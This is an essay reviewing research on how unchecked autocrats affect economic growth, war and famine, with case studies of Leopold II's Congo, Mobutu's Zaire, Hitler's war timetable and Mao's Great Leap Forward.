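Around the 57 deaths, the variance was 31% higher than expected by chance, an excess of about 4.5. Each death involves two leaders, the dead one and his successor. If their abilities are unrelated, each contributes half the excess, or 2.25, and the square root of that is 1.5. So a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth every year, which makes the country 16% richer after a decade than it would be under an average leader. When Jones and Olken pretended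 that the deaths had happened five years earlier, they found nothing unusual.

The effect came from autocracies, where the same calculation gives 2.1 points. No effect was detectable in democracies. Among autocracies, the effect was particularly strong where there were no political parties and absent where parties existed. It was also much stronger where there was no legislature.

Jones and Olken found that leaders' deaths did not raise or lower growth on average, since some successors did better and others worse. The results suggest that unchecked rulers matter a lot, but not that they are usually bad. The dead leader's age and time in office did not predict how growth would change. If old dictators start to plunder because they have little time left, growth should tend to recover when they die. Jones and Olken found no sign of this, although they could easily have missed a modest effect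 with only 57 deaths.

The contrast between autocracies and democracies may not be reliable. *Shrinking dictators* (Easterly and Pennings, 2017) reports that Johnson and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2013 with the next edition of the same growth data and found the opposite, that democratic leaders affected growth and autocrats did not. Only 22 of the dead leaders were democrats, so revisions to a few countries' figures could have reversed the result.

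### Monarchs whose parents were related

Changes in growth after a leader's death can't show what made one leader better than another. Ottinger and Voigtländer's *History's Masters* examines one possible quality, intelligence, in 339 monarchs who ruled 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. It uses grades from Frederick Adams Woods, a biologist who read historians' accounts of these monarchs in the early twentieth century and rated 123 as capable, 128 as incapable and 88 as neither. Woods also graded how well each state did during the reign, so he may have thought some monarchs clever just because their countries prospered.

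To deal with this, Ottinger and Voigtländer used differences in inbreeding among rulers. Royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing that this could harm their children. A person's coefficient of inbreeding is the chance that both copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for a child of first cousins and 25% for a child of siblings. The parents of Carlos II of Spain were uncle and niece, which would normally give 12.5%, but earlier marriages between relatives had raised his coefficient to just over 25%. He did not talk until he was four, and Spain declined under him. Carlos III, whose coefficient was 3.9%, was one of the most successful kings of his time.

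A prince usually inherited the throne regardless of ability, and his inbreeding was fixed before he was born, so differences in inbreeding come close to a random assignment of ability. Ottinger and Voigtländer used these differences to predict each monarch's ability, then compared the predictions with what happened to his state. An increase of one standard deviation in ability expanded a state's territory by about 16% over a reign and its urban population by about 14%. Neither result depends on Woods's opinion of how the state was doing. Woods also believed that marriages within successful dynasties produced better rulers, so his bias should have worked against the finding.

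Able monarchs fought fewer foreign wars but won more of their battles. But the land one king gained was usually lost by another, so the study measures the success of states, not the welfare of Europeans.

Where a parliament or similar body placed substantial limits on the monarch, his ability made almost no difference to his state's borders or urban population. A strong parliament seems to have protected a country from an incapable king, but it may also have reduced the benefit of an able one. Unlike the inbreeding of kings, the strength of parliaments was not random. Countries with strong parliaments may have had other advantages, such as good officials or rich merchants, that made the king less important.

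This evidence concerns rulers' ability rather than their patience. Carlos II's problem was not impatience, and a clever king may plan for the next month or the next century.

Besley and Reynal-Querol come closer to measuring patience in a 2017 study that Ottinger and Voigtländer cite. Using data from 1875 onwards, they found that where constraints on leaders were weak, economies grew faster under hereditary leaders than under others. They think longer time horizons led hereditary leaders to choose better policies. Hobbes and Hoppe would expect this result, but it is a correlation, and hereditary rule may also help by preventing fights over the succession.

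### Growth under personalist rule

Even if unchecked rulers affect growth more than checked ones, their countries could grow equally fast on average. Blattman and colleagues compared the averages using growth figures from 176 countries between 1961 and 2010. Growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. If two equally rich countries grew at the two autocratic rates for fifty years, the institutionalised autocracy would end up about 59% richer.

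These averages could mislead if strongmen tend to take over countries that would have grown slowly anyway. Blattman and colleagues therefore also estimated an equation of this form:

log of income per person = a × autocracy + p × personalist autocracy + effect of income in the previous four years + country effect + year effect

The country effect removes lasting differences such as geography, so the equation essentially compares each country with itself under different regimes. The year effect removes worldwide booms and slumps. Controlling for income in the previous four years accounts for the slump that often comes just before a change of regime.

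The autocracy term applies to every autocracy, and the personalist term applies only to personalist ones. So a is the gap between democracies and institutionalised autocracies, and p is the additional gap for personalist autocracies. With every measure they tried, a was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their estimates of p varied a good deal:

| What the measure of personalism captures | Estimated gap in income in the first year (p) | Statistically significant? |
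|---|---|---|
| Ruler's hold on offices and freedom from party and military limits | −1.0% | Yes |
| How few branches of government have a veto | −0.9% | Yes |
| Classification of the whole regime as personalist | −0.6% | No |
| Ruler's ties to the security forces and ruling party | +0.1% | No |
| Lack of institutional limits on the executive | +0.1% | No |
| Lack of legal limits on the president, such as courts and auditors | +0.2% | No |

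A loss of 1% in the first year is substantial, because lower income in one year tends to lower income in later years. But only two of the six measures give a clear result, and even the three designed specifically for autocracies disagree. The safest conclusion, which Blattman and colleagues emphasise, is that where autocracies do worse than democracies, the personalist ones account for the difference. This is a weaker claim than that personalist rule always slows growth.

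They also tried to find out how personalist rule might do its damage. When they measured it by the ruler's hold on offices, they found lower private investment and productivity than in institutionalised autocracies, and more riots. When they measured it by vetoes, they found that fewer children were in school, more children died young, and civil war was more likely. Neither measure was consistently linked to inflation, trade or market reforms.

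Low private investment would be expected if owners feared confiscation, either because the ruler had a short horizon or because no court could restrain him. Public investment did not fall along with private investment, which is weak evidence against the idea that personalist rulers simply have short horizons. A ruler with a short horizon should also neglect the government's long-term projects. However, public investment includes projects that add more to the ruler's prestige than to economic growth.

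The estimates changed little when Blattman and colleagues controlled for how long the leader had served. But time in office poorly predicts how much longer a leader will stay, so short horizons could still explain part of the gap.

### Which checks help

The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, suggests in its summary of the paper that foreign governments focus on strengthening checks on rulers instead of simply promoting democracy. This advice is less useful because it is unclear which checks help.

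*Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen 2018) compared autocracies over a much longer period, with some records going back to 1789. Autocracies whose legislatures could question and investigate the ruler did not have faster-growing economies than other autocracies, and there was weak evidence that their economies grew slightly slower.

Party strength was a better predictor of growth. Yearly growth was about 1.8 percentage points higher with the strongest parties than with the weakest, judged by such things as organisation and links to society. Single-party regimes also grew about one percentage point faster than personalist regimes and about 1.2 points faster than monarchies. The result for monarchies counts against Hoppe's view.

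A party can outlive its leader, and its younger members need it to be in good shape when their turn to lead comes, so they have a reason to stop him from ruining the country. This would fit Clague and colleagues' results for ruling parties. Members of an autocrat's legislature may not have that reason. If most of them are landowners, they may use their power to block factories that would draw workers away from their estates.

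Knutsen's finding about legislatures is consistent with Jones and Olken's, because a legislature could block a ruler's best ideas as well as his worst. Growth would then depend less on who ruled, but average growth would stay the same.

Knutsen also tested selectorate theory, which predicts better policies when a ruler needs more supporters. Autocracies with larger groups of supporters did not grow significantly faster. But his data on supporters cover fewer than 70 countries and stop in 1920, so this is a weak test of the theory for modern dictatorships.

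### Miracles and disasters

Economic growth varies much more among autocracies than among democracies. Knutsen calculated average growth for each country in each decade from 1790. The mean was 1.0% a year in autocracies and 2.4% in democracies, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 2.1 points. In the worst 5% of autocratic decades, income per person fell by at least 2.7% a year, or about a quarter over the decade, compared with at least 0.5% a year in the worst 5% of democratic decades.

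Growth also varies widely among autocracies over longer periods. Between 1950 and 2000, income per person grew by almost 6% a year in Taiwan and shrank by nearly 2% a year in the Democratic Republic of Congo, both of which were mostly autocratic. None of the relatively democratic countries was poorer in 2000 than in 1950.

Some of this spread reflects differences between countries other than their regimes. When Knutsen compared each country with itself over time, the link between autocracy and erratic growth weakened and was statistically significant on only one of his two measures of democracy. The same kind of comparison still showed that autocracy raised the chance of a fall in income in a given year by about five percentage points, compared with an overall chance of 34%.

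We should expect a few spectacular successes at the top of this range even if rulers make no difference, so they are not good evidence that a wise ruler can achieve more if nobody gets in his way. Admirers of benevolent autocracy draw that conclusion from them, and their favourite example is Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore.

Suppose that a hundred rulers govern for ten years each and none of them has any effect on growth. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 6 points, as it did in the countries Jones and Olken studied, then average growth over ten years has a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The luckiest ruler's country can be expected to grow nearly 5 points a year faster than normal, and he will probably get the credit. Because growth is more erratic in autocracies, the luckiest and unluckiest rulers are both more likely to be autocrats than democrats.

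Easterly and Pennings tried to separate leaders' contributions from luck with a method that economists use to judge schoolteachers. A teacher whose class does well in a test may be good or may just have had a good class, so economists give her only part of the credit. In its simplest form, the share of unusual growth to credit to a leader is

share = L² / (L² + N²/T)

Here L is the standard deviation of leaders' true effects on growth, N is the standard deviation of growth from year to year, and T is the number of years in office. If L is 1.5 points and N is 6 points, a leader should get about 24% of the credit after five years and 56% after twenty. If his country has grown 4 points faster than normal for five years, the best guess is that he contributed about 1 of those points.

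The full method also allows for lasting differences between countries. Using it, Easterly and Pennings found that a leader should typically get only an eighth to a quarter of the credit for faster growth, or of the blame for slower growth. In one set of growth data, autocrats' effects varied more than those of democratic leaders, while in another the two varied equally.

They did find a few autocrats who seemed to be good for growth in every dataset they used, including Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea, Emílio Médici of Brazil and Seretse Khama of Botswana. But Botswana counts as a success for democracy in Knutsen's study, where it was the fastest-growing of the relatively democratic countries. Some researchers classify it as an autocracy because Khama's party never lost an election, although he held them regularly.

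*Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found that few individual leaders had made a statistically significant contribution to growth, and concluded that it is hard to know who is good for growth and who isn't. This makes the records of Lee and other rulers poor evidence for giving someone else the same power, though it doesn't prove that any of them was merely lucky.

In *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, Rizio and Skali (2020) studied 133 countries between 1858 and 2010 and counted the autocrats whose countries grew unusually fast or unusually slowly. The number with fast growth was no larger than chance would predict, but the number with slow growth was significantly larger.

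Rizio and Skali then compared growth before and after these rulers took power. Under the apparently successful autocrats, growth in the first five or ten years was no better than before, so they seem to have inherited a boom. Under the unsuccessful ones, growth fell. Ten years may be too short to judge a patient ruler, since schools and railways may take longer to raise growth. That would explain slow early growth, but not why bad autocrats are so much easier to find than good ones.

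Even if good and bad rulers were equally common, people would gain on average only if they could remove the bad ones. Suppose each ruler has an even chance of adding 2 percentage points to yearly growth or subtracting 2. A country that has to keep one ruler for twenty years gains nothing on average. If it can replace a bad ruler every five years and keep a good one, it gains an average of about 1.1 points a year over the same period.

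This assumes that people can recognise a bad ruler after five years. Easterly and Pennings' work suggests that they can't do so from growth figures alone, but they can notice a famine, or a president's relatives emptying the central bank, without those figures.

### War and nuclear weapons

War can do harm much faster than bad economic policy. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks studied which autocrats start military conflicts. She sorted autocracies by whether anyone inside the regime could punish the leader and whether the people around him were civilians or soldiers.

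Civilian regimes whose leaders had to answer to powerful colleagues were no more aggressive overall than democracies. Personalist regimes and military juntas started more conflicts, even though a junta's officers can remove their leader. Weeks argues that officers are more inclined than civilians to see force as a good solution, so they are less likely to punish a leader for using it.

Weeks gives two reasons why personalist rulers are aggressive. Nobody can reliably restrain or remove them, and many of them fought their way to power, so they were probably inclined to use force before they ruled. *The Politics of Diversion* suggests that fear of a coup could be another reason.

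Making personalist rulers more secure should make them less aggressive if they fight because they fear a coup, but it could make them more aggressive if they fight because nobody can punish them for it. In her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Weeks found that personalist rulers were more likely than other autocrats to stay in power after a military defeat. This supports the second explanation, because a ruler who can lose a war and keep his job has less reason to avoid one.

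Other evidence about war is less clear. Blattman and colleagues found more civil war in personalist autocracies with one of their measures but not with another. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after a leader's death, but wars are so rare that a study of 57 deaths could hardly have detected a change.

Christopher Way and Weeks found in *Making It Personal* (2014) that personalist dictatorships were substantially more likely than other regimes to seek nuclear weapons. A personalist ruler may want a bomb to deter foreign powers from overthrowing him, especially if he has kept his own army weak for fear of a coup. He also has fewer colleagues who can object to the cost or the danger. But few countries have tried to build a bomb, so the result rests on a small number of programmes.

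A nuclear bomb usually takes many years to build, so rulers who start a weapons programme must be planning ahead. They do so largely for their own survival, and their subjects bear much of the expense, the sanctions and the risk of attack.

A ruler who wants a nuclear weapon may also be unable to manage the project. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi had weakened their own states so much that they struggled to supervise their scientists or find out how the work was going. Gaddafi pursued nuclear weapons on and off for about three decades and gave up in 2003 without building one.

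## Rulers who plundered: Leopold II in the Congo and Mobutu in Zaire

For 23 years, Leopold II ruled one country with a parliament and another without one. He became king of the Belgians in 1865 and, in 1885, also became the personal sovereign of the Congo Free State, which was more than seventy times the size of Belgium. His case is unusually useful because it helps show how a particular ruler would have behaved if somebody had been able to stop him, which growth statistics can't do. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, calls it a nearly perfect natural experiment.

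### A king with two governments

In Belgium Leopold had more power than most constitutional monarchs, and he twice got rid of cabinets whose policies he disliked. But he needed parliament to support his ministers and vote for taxes, and he complained openly that the constitution restricted him. At first parliament answered to few people, since only about 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote.

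Belgium industrialised quickly during Leopold's reign. With his support, the government began a large programme of road and railway building in 1886, and a law of 1889 banned the employment of children under twelve. Bueno de Mesquita gives Leopold much of the credit, perhaps too much. Violent strikes broke out in 1886, so fear of the workers probably contributed to both measures. Bueno de Mesquita also claims that Belgium's fuel use grew faster because of Leopold, but in the equation he prints, it grew more slowly under Leopold than in other years.

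No Belgian minister had authority over the Congo. When the Belgian parliament allowed Leopold to become head of the new state in 1885, it declared that the link between the two countries was purely personal. He ruled the Congo by decree from Brussels and never visited it. He had won recognition from other governments by promising to end the slave trade and admit traders of every nation, but nobody in the Congo could hold him to these promises.

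Leopold lacked money. To keep his claim, he had to show that he actually controlled the territory, which was expensive. In 1890 Belgium lent him 25 million francs without interest and gained the right to annex the Congo ten years later. His hold on the colony was therefore much less secure than his throne, and he needed revenue quickly.

### The rubber system

In 1891 and 1892 Leopold decreed that the state owned all the land in the Congo and any raw materials found on it, despite his promise of free trade. Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* describes how two companies in the north, Abir and Anversoise, received monopolies in 1892 over two river basins full of wild rubber. Leopold was the majority shareholder in both companies. The pneumatic tyre had just created a huge demand for rubber, and collecting wild rubber took a lot of labour but almost no capital.

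One or two European agents ran each collecting post. They counted the men in the surrounding villages and taxed each man about 4 kg of dried rubber every two weeks. Between 25 and 80 sentries with rifles guarded a new post, and another 65 to 100 lived in the villages. The companies recruited sentries from other parts of the Congo so that they would be more willing to use violence. If a man brought too little rubber, sentries might whip him, hold his family hostage or kill him. In July 1902, 44 chiefs from the villages around a single post were in prison. Soldiers had to turn in a human hand for every bullet they used, to prove that they had not wasted ammunition, and witnesses reported that some cut hands from living people.

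In McGuire and Olson's model, an autocrat limits his taxes because heavy taxes discourage work. Leopold's regime in the Congo largely removed that limit by using hostages and rifles to force people to work. In one district, men spent about ten of every fourteen days in the forest looking for rubber, a tax of about 71% of their time.

The men who enforced the quotas also had reason to hurry. Agents earned more when they delivered more rubber. A soldier told a missionary that the local commissioner had promised to shorten the soldiers' service if they brought in plenty of severed hands. Even if Leopold had wanted to preserve the colony for his heirs, his agents' pay would still have rewarded them for behaving like roving bandits.

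By 1905, collectors had nearly exhausted the delicate vines that produced most of the rubber, although long contracts might have encouraged the companies to protect them. Abir's contract ran for thirty years and Anversoise's for fifty, but both companies left in 1906.

Even a patient owner might have stripped the Congo's rubber vines if he expected the price of rubber to collapse. Suppose a stretch of forest yields rubber worth 10 a year if men tap the vines carefully, or 80 at once if they strip them. An owner who is certain to keep the forest and discounts by 3% a year values careful tapping at about 333 if he expects the price to hold. If he expects plantations to make wild rubber worthless in eight years, he values careful tapping at only about 70, so he strips the vines. Planters in Asia were already growing rubber trees during the boom, and competition from plantations helped bring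 the price down sharply after 1910.

The rubber boom may explain why Leopold was in a hurry, but he could have moved quickly and still paid people to collect rubber. He didn't pay them because he cared little or nothing about their welfare. He did think about posterity in Belgium, where he spent Congo money on monuments and parks. In 1900 he offered the Belgian state many of his estates on condition that it never sell them.

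### How many people died

The most widely quoted figure is ten million deaths. Bueno de Mesquita writes that Leopold's regime may have killed that many people. Lowes and Montero use the figure for all deaths between 1880 and 1920, which they put at about half the population. That period includes the twelve years after Leopold lost the colony.

Nobody took a census before or during Leopold's rule. An official Belgian commission estimated in 1919 that the population had halved since the early days of European rule, and officials in the 1920s put the population at about ten million. If both estimates are right, it fell by about ten million, from about twenty million. Other estimates of the decline go as low as 1.2 million, mainly because they start from a much smaller population, and the evidence isn't good enough to narrow the range.

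The fall in population includes people who were murdered, but also people who fled, children who were never born, and deaths from sleeping sickness and other diseases. The rubber system made many of these other losses worse. Men who spent most of their time in the forest couldn't tend their fields, sentries took livestock, and hungry people were more likely to die of disease.

The damage has also lasted, though the concessions ran for only 14 years. Lowes and Montero compared people living just inside the old boundaries of the two concessions with those just outside. The boundaries followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so the places on either side were probably similar beforehand. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people inside were less educated, poorer and less healthy. Their village chiefs were also 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, perhaps because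 the companies had replaced uncooperative chiefs with obedient ones whose families kept the position.

### How Leopold lost the Congo

Edmund Morel, who worked for a shipping company, noticed that ships brought rubber and ivory from the Congo but took back little except weapons. He concluded that nobody was paying the people who collected the rubber, and began a campaign against Leopold. The British government sent its consul, Roger Casement, to investigate, and published his report in 1904. Leopold then appointed his own commission of inquiry, which confirmed many of the accusations. In 1908, under pressure at home and abroad, he handed the Congo over to Belgium, which promised him 50 million francs in gratitude as part of the settlement.

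Foreign critics and the Belgian parliament eventually checked Leopold, but very slowly. By the time they took the Congo from him, his companies had stripped its northern forests. Losing the colony was hardly a punishment, because he had made so much money there.

The handover allows a second comparison, because the Congolese were still Africans ruled by Belgians, but their government now answered to a parliament. Bueno de Mesquita considers rule by the Belgian state a significant improvement on Leopold's. However, *After Red Rubber*, a study of the years from 1908 to 1914, describes continuing violence by companies, soldiers and officials in the Aruwimi district. In April 1910, one official there was massacring villagers who refused to collect wild rubber. It is hard to credit parliament alone for any improvement, because there was less rubber left to collect and its price soon fell.

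### What the same ruler in two countries can show

Leopold was the same man in Belgium and the Congo, so his patience, intelligence and upbringing can't by themselves explain why he treated the two countries so differently. Bueno de Mesquita explains the difference with selectorate theory. In Belgium, Leopold needed the support of many people, so he had to provide things that many people wanted. In the Congo, he needed only his officers and their soldiers, and could pay them out of what they took. Bueno de Mesquita thinks the Congo shows the real Leopold, because he was free to choose how to rule there.

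Belgium and the Congo also differed in ways other than the checks on Leopold's power. The Congolese were conquered Africans who lived thousands of miles from Belgian voters and newspapers, and they had valuable rubber. Racism probably also helps explain why there were no checks. Belgian politicians let Leopold have power over Africans that they would never have let him have over Belgians.

Bueno de Mesquita argues against a racial explanation for the plunder by pointing out that Mobutu, who was Congolese, plundered the same country. Mobutu's case shows that plunder doesn't require racism, but racism may still have made a difference under Leopold, whose regime killed far more people.

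Other colonies are a better test of what a parliament does for people who can't vote for it. Lowes and Montero point out that all the major colonial powers granted concessions to private companies, and that in sub-Saharan Africa these companies typically used violence to extract resources. France granted such concessions while it was a parliamentary republic. Bueno de Mesquita thinks parliaments restrained other colonial powers at least modestly, and that those powers' atrocities were not as bad as Leopold's. Even so, parliaments protected Africans far less than they protected their own voters.

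### What Mobutu took

Joseph Mobutu, an army officer, seized power in 1965, five years after the Congo became independent. By 1966 he was ruling by decree, and he later renamed the country Zaire and himself Mobutu Sese Seko. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2003) report in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* that between 15% and 20% of the state's operating budget went directly to him in the 1970s. Robinson cites 17% to 22%. In 1977 Mobutu's family took $71 million from the national bank.

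In November 1973 Mobutu ordered the transfer of foreign-owned businesses to Zairian citizens. Many newly independent countries nationalised foreign firms in those years, so the order alone is weak evidence that he was short-sighted. But most of the firms went to him and his associates, and the transfer was disastrous for the economy. In 1977 he invited foreign investors back, but they showed little interest. He had made one large gain and lost much of the investment that might have followed, as Olson would have predicted.

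Mobutu also moved money abroad and bought houses there. By the early 1980s, estimates of his personal fortune had reached $5 billion, but nobody has found anything like that much. The Swiss authorities froze about 7.7 million francs after his fall and released it to his heirs in 2009. He may have spent or hidden the rest, or paid it to supporters, and the estimates may also have been much too high.

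Meanwhile the country's roads and economy collapsed. According to a 1979 article that Robinson cites, only 6,000 of the 90,000 miles of road that existed at independence were left. Annual copper production at Gécamines, the state mining company, fell from more than 400,000 tonnes in the mid-1980s to under 50,000 by 1994. By 1992 income per person was less than half its 1960 level.

### How he kept rivals weak

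Mobutu changed the membership of his party's ruling bureau about a dozen times in its first decade. Of the 212 people who held top positions in the regime during his first ten years, 29 went straight from office to prison, and he removed and punished another 26 for disloyalty or dishonesty. He often forgave the people he had punished. Nguza Karl-i-Bond was foreign minister until 1977, when the regime accused him of treason and sentenced him to death. Mobutu freed him in 1979 and made him prime minister. By 1981 Karl-i-Bond was in exile, where he wrote a book attacking the regime, but by 1985 he was back in favour and became ambassador to the United States.

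Acemoglu and colleagues built a model to explain how a ruler with so few supporters could last so long. In the model, two groups of producers can remove the ruler, but only if they act together. If one group proposes removing him, he can tax that group heavily and offer the proceeds to the other, along with any money he has from minerals and foreign aid.

Suppose removing him would be worth 10 a year to the second group. If the group discounts the future by 10% a year, it values his removal at 100. A ruler who can offer it 120 at once will keep its support. The first group foresees this and never proposes removing him, so he doesn't have to pay. If 30 of the 120 came from foreign aid and the donors stopped paying, he could offer only 90 and would fall. He would also fall if the second group discounted by only 5% a year, because it would then value his removal at 200. In this model, the ruler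 survives partly because his subjects have short time horizons.

Mobutu had income from both minerals and foreign aid. Acemoglu and colleagues note that he attempted reforms only when economic conditions threatened the flow of foreign money. Erwin Blumenthal, a German central banker whom the International Monetary Fund had placed in Zaire's central bank, reported in 1982 that Mobutu's creditors had no prospect of getting their money back. They kept lending, partly because Mobutu was a Western ally in the Cold War.

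### Did he expect to fall, or fear development?

Mobutu ruled for 32 years, but he couldn't have known that he would. A ruler who faced the average 11% yearly risk of removal that Papaioannou and van Zanden found in Africa and the Near East would have about a 2.4% chance of lasting that long, so among many rulers a few would do it by luck. Mobutu also had reasons to fear losing power. In 1977, for example, he needed Moroccan troops and French help to defeat rebels who had invaded from Angola.

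Mobutu's money abroad is the best evidence that he expected to fall, because it was useful mainly if he had to leave. But he also invested heavily in things he couldn't take with him. According to Robinson, his agricultural company produced about a quarter of the country's rubber and cocoa, and together with related businesses it held almost half of the country's cattle. He would probably have sold the cattle if he had expected to lose power within a year or two.

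Robinson thinks Mobutu let the roads decay because good roads would have helped his opponents organise, as in the models where development threatens a ruler. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2014), Acemoglu and Robinson give a similar reason why Mobutu didn't make Zaire prosperous, which would have let him buy a Concorde instead of renting one.

What Mobutu chose to build is better evidence than the state of the roads, which would also have decayed if he had only been stealing the maintenance budget. In the 1970s he began a power line about 1,700 km long, from a dam near the Atlantic to the copper mines of Katanga, a province that had tried to secede in 1960. The line took years to finish and supplied few of the towns along the way. Many observers suspected that he wanted to be able to cut off Katanga's electricity. If they were right, he planned far ahead when a project strengthened his control.

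The decay of the mines is harder to explain as a precaution against rivals. Copper paid for Mobutu's regime, so a ruler who meant to stay should have maintained them. He may have lost control of the people stealing from them, or he may have stopped planning ahead as he grew older and his position weakened. Most of the fall in copper output came after the mid-1980s, and Western governments cut their aid when the Cold War ended. For his first two decades in power, fear of rivals seems to explain his conduct better than an expectation of losing power soon. By the 1990s he may well have also had a short time horizon.

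Mobutu's treatment of the army fits this account. He kept it weak and divided because its officers were most able to overthrow him, and he relied on foreign troops in emergencies. In 1991 unpaid soldiers mutinied and looted several cities. When rebels backed by Rwanda invaded in 1996, no Western government sent troops to save him, and his own army mostly ran away. Bueno de Mesquita adds that Mobutu's soldiers knew he was dying of cancer and could no longer count on him to pay them. He fled in May 1997 and died in Morocco that September.

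## Rulers with long plans: Hitler, Mao, Ceaușescu and Lee Kuan Yew

Unlike Leopold and Mobutu, who did most of their damage through plunder, Adolf Hitler, Mao Zedong and Nicolae Ceaușescu did much of theirs while pursuing goals years or decades away. They were usually in a hurry. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, planned at least as far ahead, and his country became rich. So a distant goal is not enough to cause a disaster. We also need to know why the other three rushed and why nobody stopped them.

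### Hitler and the length of one life

Ten days before Germany invaded Poland, Hitler (1939), in *Hitler’s Speech to the Commanders in Chief (August 22, 1939)*, told his senior officers why he wanted war soon. He said that essentially everything depended on his own existence, and that probably nobody else would ever have so much authority over the German people, yet a criminal or a lunatic could kill him at any time. He expected the circumstances favouring Germany to last only two or three more years. "No one knows how much longer I shall live," he said. "Therefore, better a conflict now." The next day, he told the British ambassador that he would rather fight at 50 than at 55 or 60.

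Hitler had already reasoned this way in November 1937, at a secret meeting with his foreign minister and military chiefs. Prosecutors later read from the minutes at Nuremberg, and PHDN (1945), a French history website, reproduces the transcript. Hitler said the subject was too important to discuss in full cabinet, as other governments would. He asked his listeners to treat his words as his last will if he died. He meant to win more territory for Germany by 1943–45 at the latest, if he was still alive, because he thought that after that rival powers would be better armed and the leaders of the Nazi movement would be getting old.

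A man who thinks like this may hurry even if he is perfectly patient. Suppose a plan takes ten years and only the present ruler can carry it through. If he stays in power, the plan has a 30% chance of success if he starts now and 40% if he first spends five years preparing. If his yearly risk of death or removal is 2%, starting now gives him a 25% chance of success overall and waiting gives him 30%, so he waits. If the risk is 8%, the chances are 13% and 11%, so he starts now. If he trusted his successors to finish the job, he would wait in either case.

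The selfish ruler in the earlier examples responded to danger by taking what he could, whereas a ruler with a mission responds by taking big risks, provided he thinks nobody can replace him.

The journalist and historian Sebastian Haffner thought Hitler meant what he said about his age. In *The Meaning of Hitler* (1978), he argued that Hitler made Germany's timetable fit his own life expectancy and never built a state that could function without him. Other historians put more weight on the arms race. Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that Germany was short of steel and foreign currency and was about to lose its lead in weapons. If so, waiting would have lowered Hitler's chances, and even an immortal ruler bent on conquest would have had reason to attack in 1939.

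Hitler gave his officers that reason too. He said that Germany's economy could hold out for only a few more years, and that Britain would not strengthen its navy substantially before 1941 or 1942. But he had helped to create the time pressure by rearming so fast. The army's leaders had also pressed for rapid rearmament, for their own reasons, according to Ian Kershaw's biography *Hitler* (2009).

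A. J. P. Taylor went further in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961) and denied that Hitler had a timetable. Hitler certainly improvised, but a ruler can keep one goal for twenty years while improvising how to reach it. Hitler told his officers that he had meant to fight the West first and had changed his mind when Poland would not cooperate. In another speech that November, which PHDN (1945) also reproduces, he described Bohemia and Poland as steps he could not take in a single effort, and admitted he had been unsure whether to turn east or west.

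These speeches are imperfect evidence, because Hitler was trying to persuade his generals and the surviving notes of the August speech differ. But he spoke of his own death in several settings over two years. In the November speech, two weeks after a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall minutes after he had left, he called himself irreplaceable. He also told his commanders that the moment was favourable and might not be in six months, according to the trial record on PHDN (1946). His mortality was probably one of several reasons for his haste, but it is hard to say how much it contributed.

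By then hardly anyone could refuse him. The war minister, the army's commander and the foreign minister had all raised objections at the 1937 meeting. The History Place reports that the war minister and the army's commander lost their posts within three months through trumped-up scandals, after which Hitler took supreme command himself. The accusation against the army's commander was false, but the war minister really had married a woman with a police record, and Hitler had been a witness at the wedding. Hitler used the scandals to remove both men. His cabinet met for the last time in February 1938.

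Hitler's plan was supposed to benefit Germans for generations, but he cared little about the Germans alive at the time. In March 1945, with the war lost, he ordered the country's bridges, factories and power stations destroyed. He told his armaments minister, Albert Speer, that it was unnecessary to preserve what the people would need to survive, because they had proved to be the weaker nation. Speer and many local officials quietly disobeyed.

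### Mao's paper harvests

Mao also shortened his timetable. In November 1957 he announced that China would overtake Britain in steel within fifteen years, and by the middle of 1958 he was talking about two or three. His government set out to double steel output in a single year. It merged farms into huge communes, and tens of millions of peasants left the fields to dig reservoirs or smelt iron in backyard furnaces. Mao was 64, but there is less evidence than in Hitler's case that he was hurrying because he feared he would die first. He seems to have hurried mainly because the early reports were so good.

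The reports were false because local officials competed to announce record harvests. Officials were praised for high figures and could be accused of disloyalty for honest ones, an example of the dictator's dilemma. The government claimed a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but the real harvest was about 200 million. Some communes served unlimited free meals that autumn, while the state took grain to feed the cities, build up reserves and pay for imported machinery.

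China's harvest fell by about 15% per person in 1959, but the state increased its collections. The countryside as a whole still had enough to eat. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) estimates that rural people had an average of 2,329 calories a day after the state took its share. People needed about 804 to stay alive and 1,871 to do heavy work and raise healthy children. The figure of 804 seems very low for months on end, but the average was above the higher threshold too. Some regions must therefore have had far less than others.

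Meng and colleagues found that, in the famine years, more people died in the regions that grew more grain per head. This is the reverse of what anyone would expect, and it didn't happen in normal years. Their explanation is that officials set each region's deliveries in advance, from past harvests, and tried to leave peasants everywhere with about enough to work on. Productive regions therefore had to give up a larger share. Suppose officials meant to leave 220 kg of grain per person in each of two equally populous regions, and the harvest then came in 15% below what they expected:

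| Kilograms of grain per person | Productive region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 500 | 300 |
| Delivery fixed in advance | 280 | 80 |
| Actual harvest | 425 | 255 |
| Left to eat | 145 | 175 |

If people need 150 kg to survive, the average of 160 kg is enough, but people in the productive region starve. The bad harvest reduced output there by 75 kg per person, compared with 45 kg in the poor region, and officials did not lower the productive region's deliveries to make up for its larger loss. They could have prevented the starvation by moving a little grain there from the poor region or by collecting less from the productive one.

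Meng and colleagues calculate that this mechanism accounts for 32–43% of the deaths. To check that false harvest figures were not producing the pattern, they estimated production from weather and soil instead. They also cite a study by James Kung and Shuo Chen that attributes about 16% of deaths to the political radicalism of provincial leaders. That leaves a large share of the deaths to other causes, such as the loss of farm labour to the furnaces.

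A mild form of this policy existed before the Leap and continued long after it, so Mao's distant goal did not create the rigidity. The Leap made the policy deadly by increasing what the state took, reducing what farmers grew and making officials afraid to report the shortfall.

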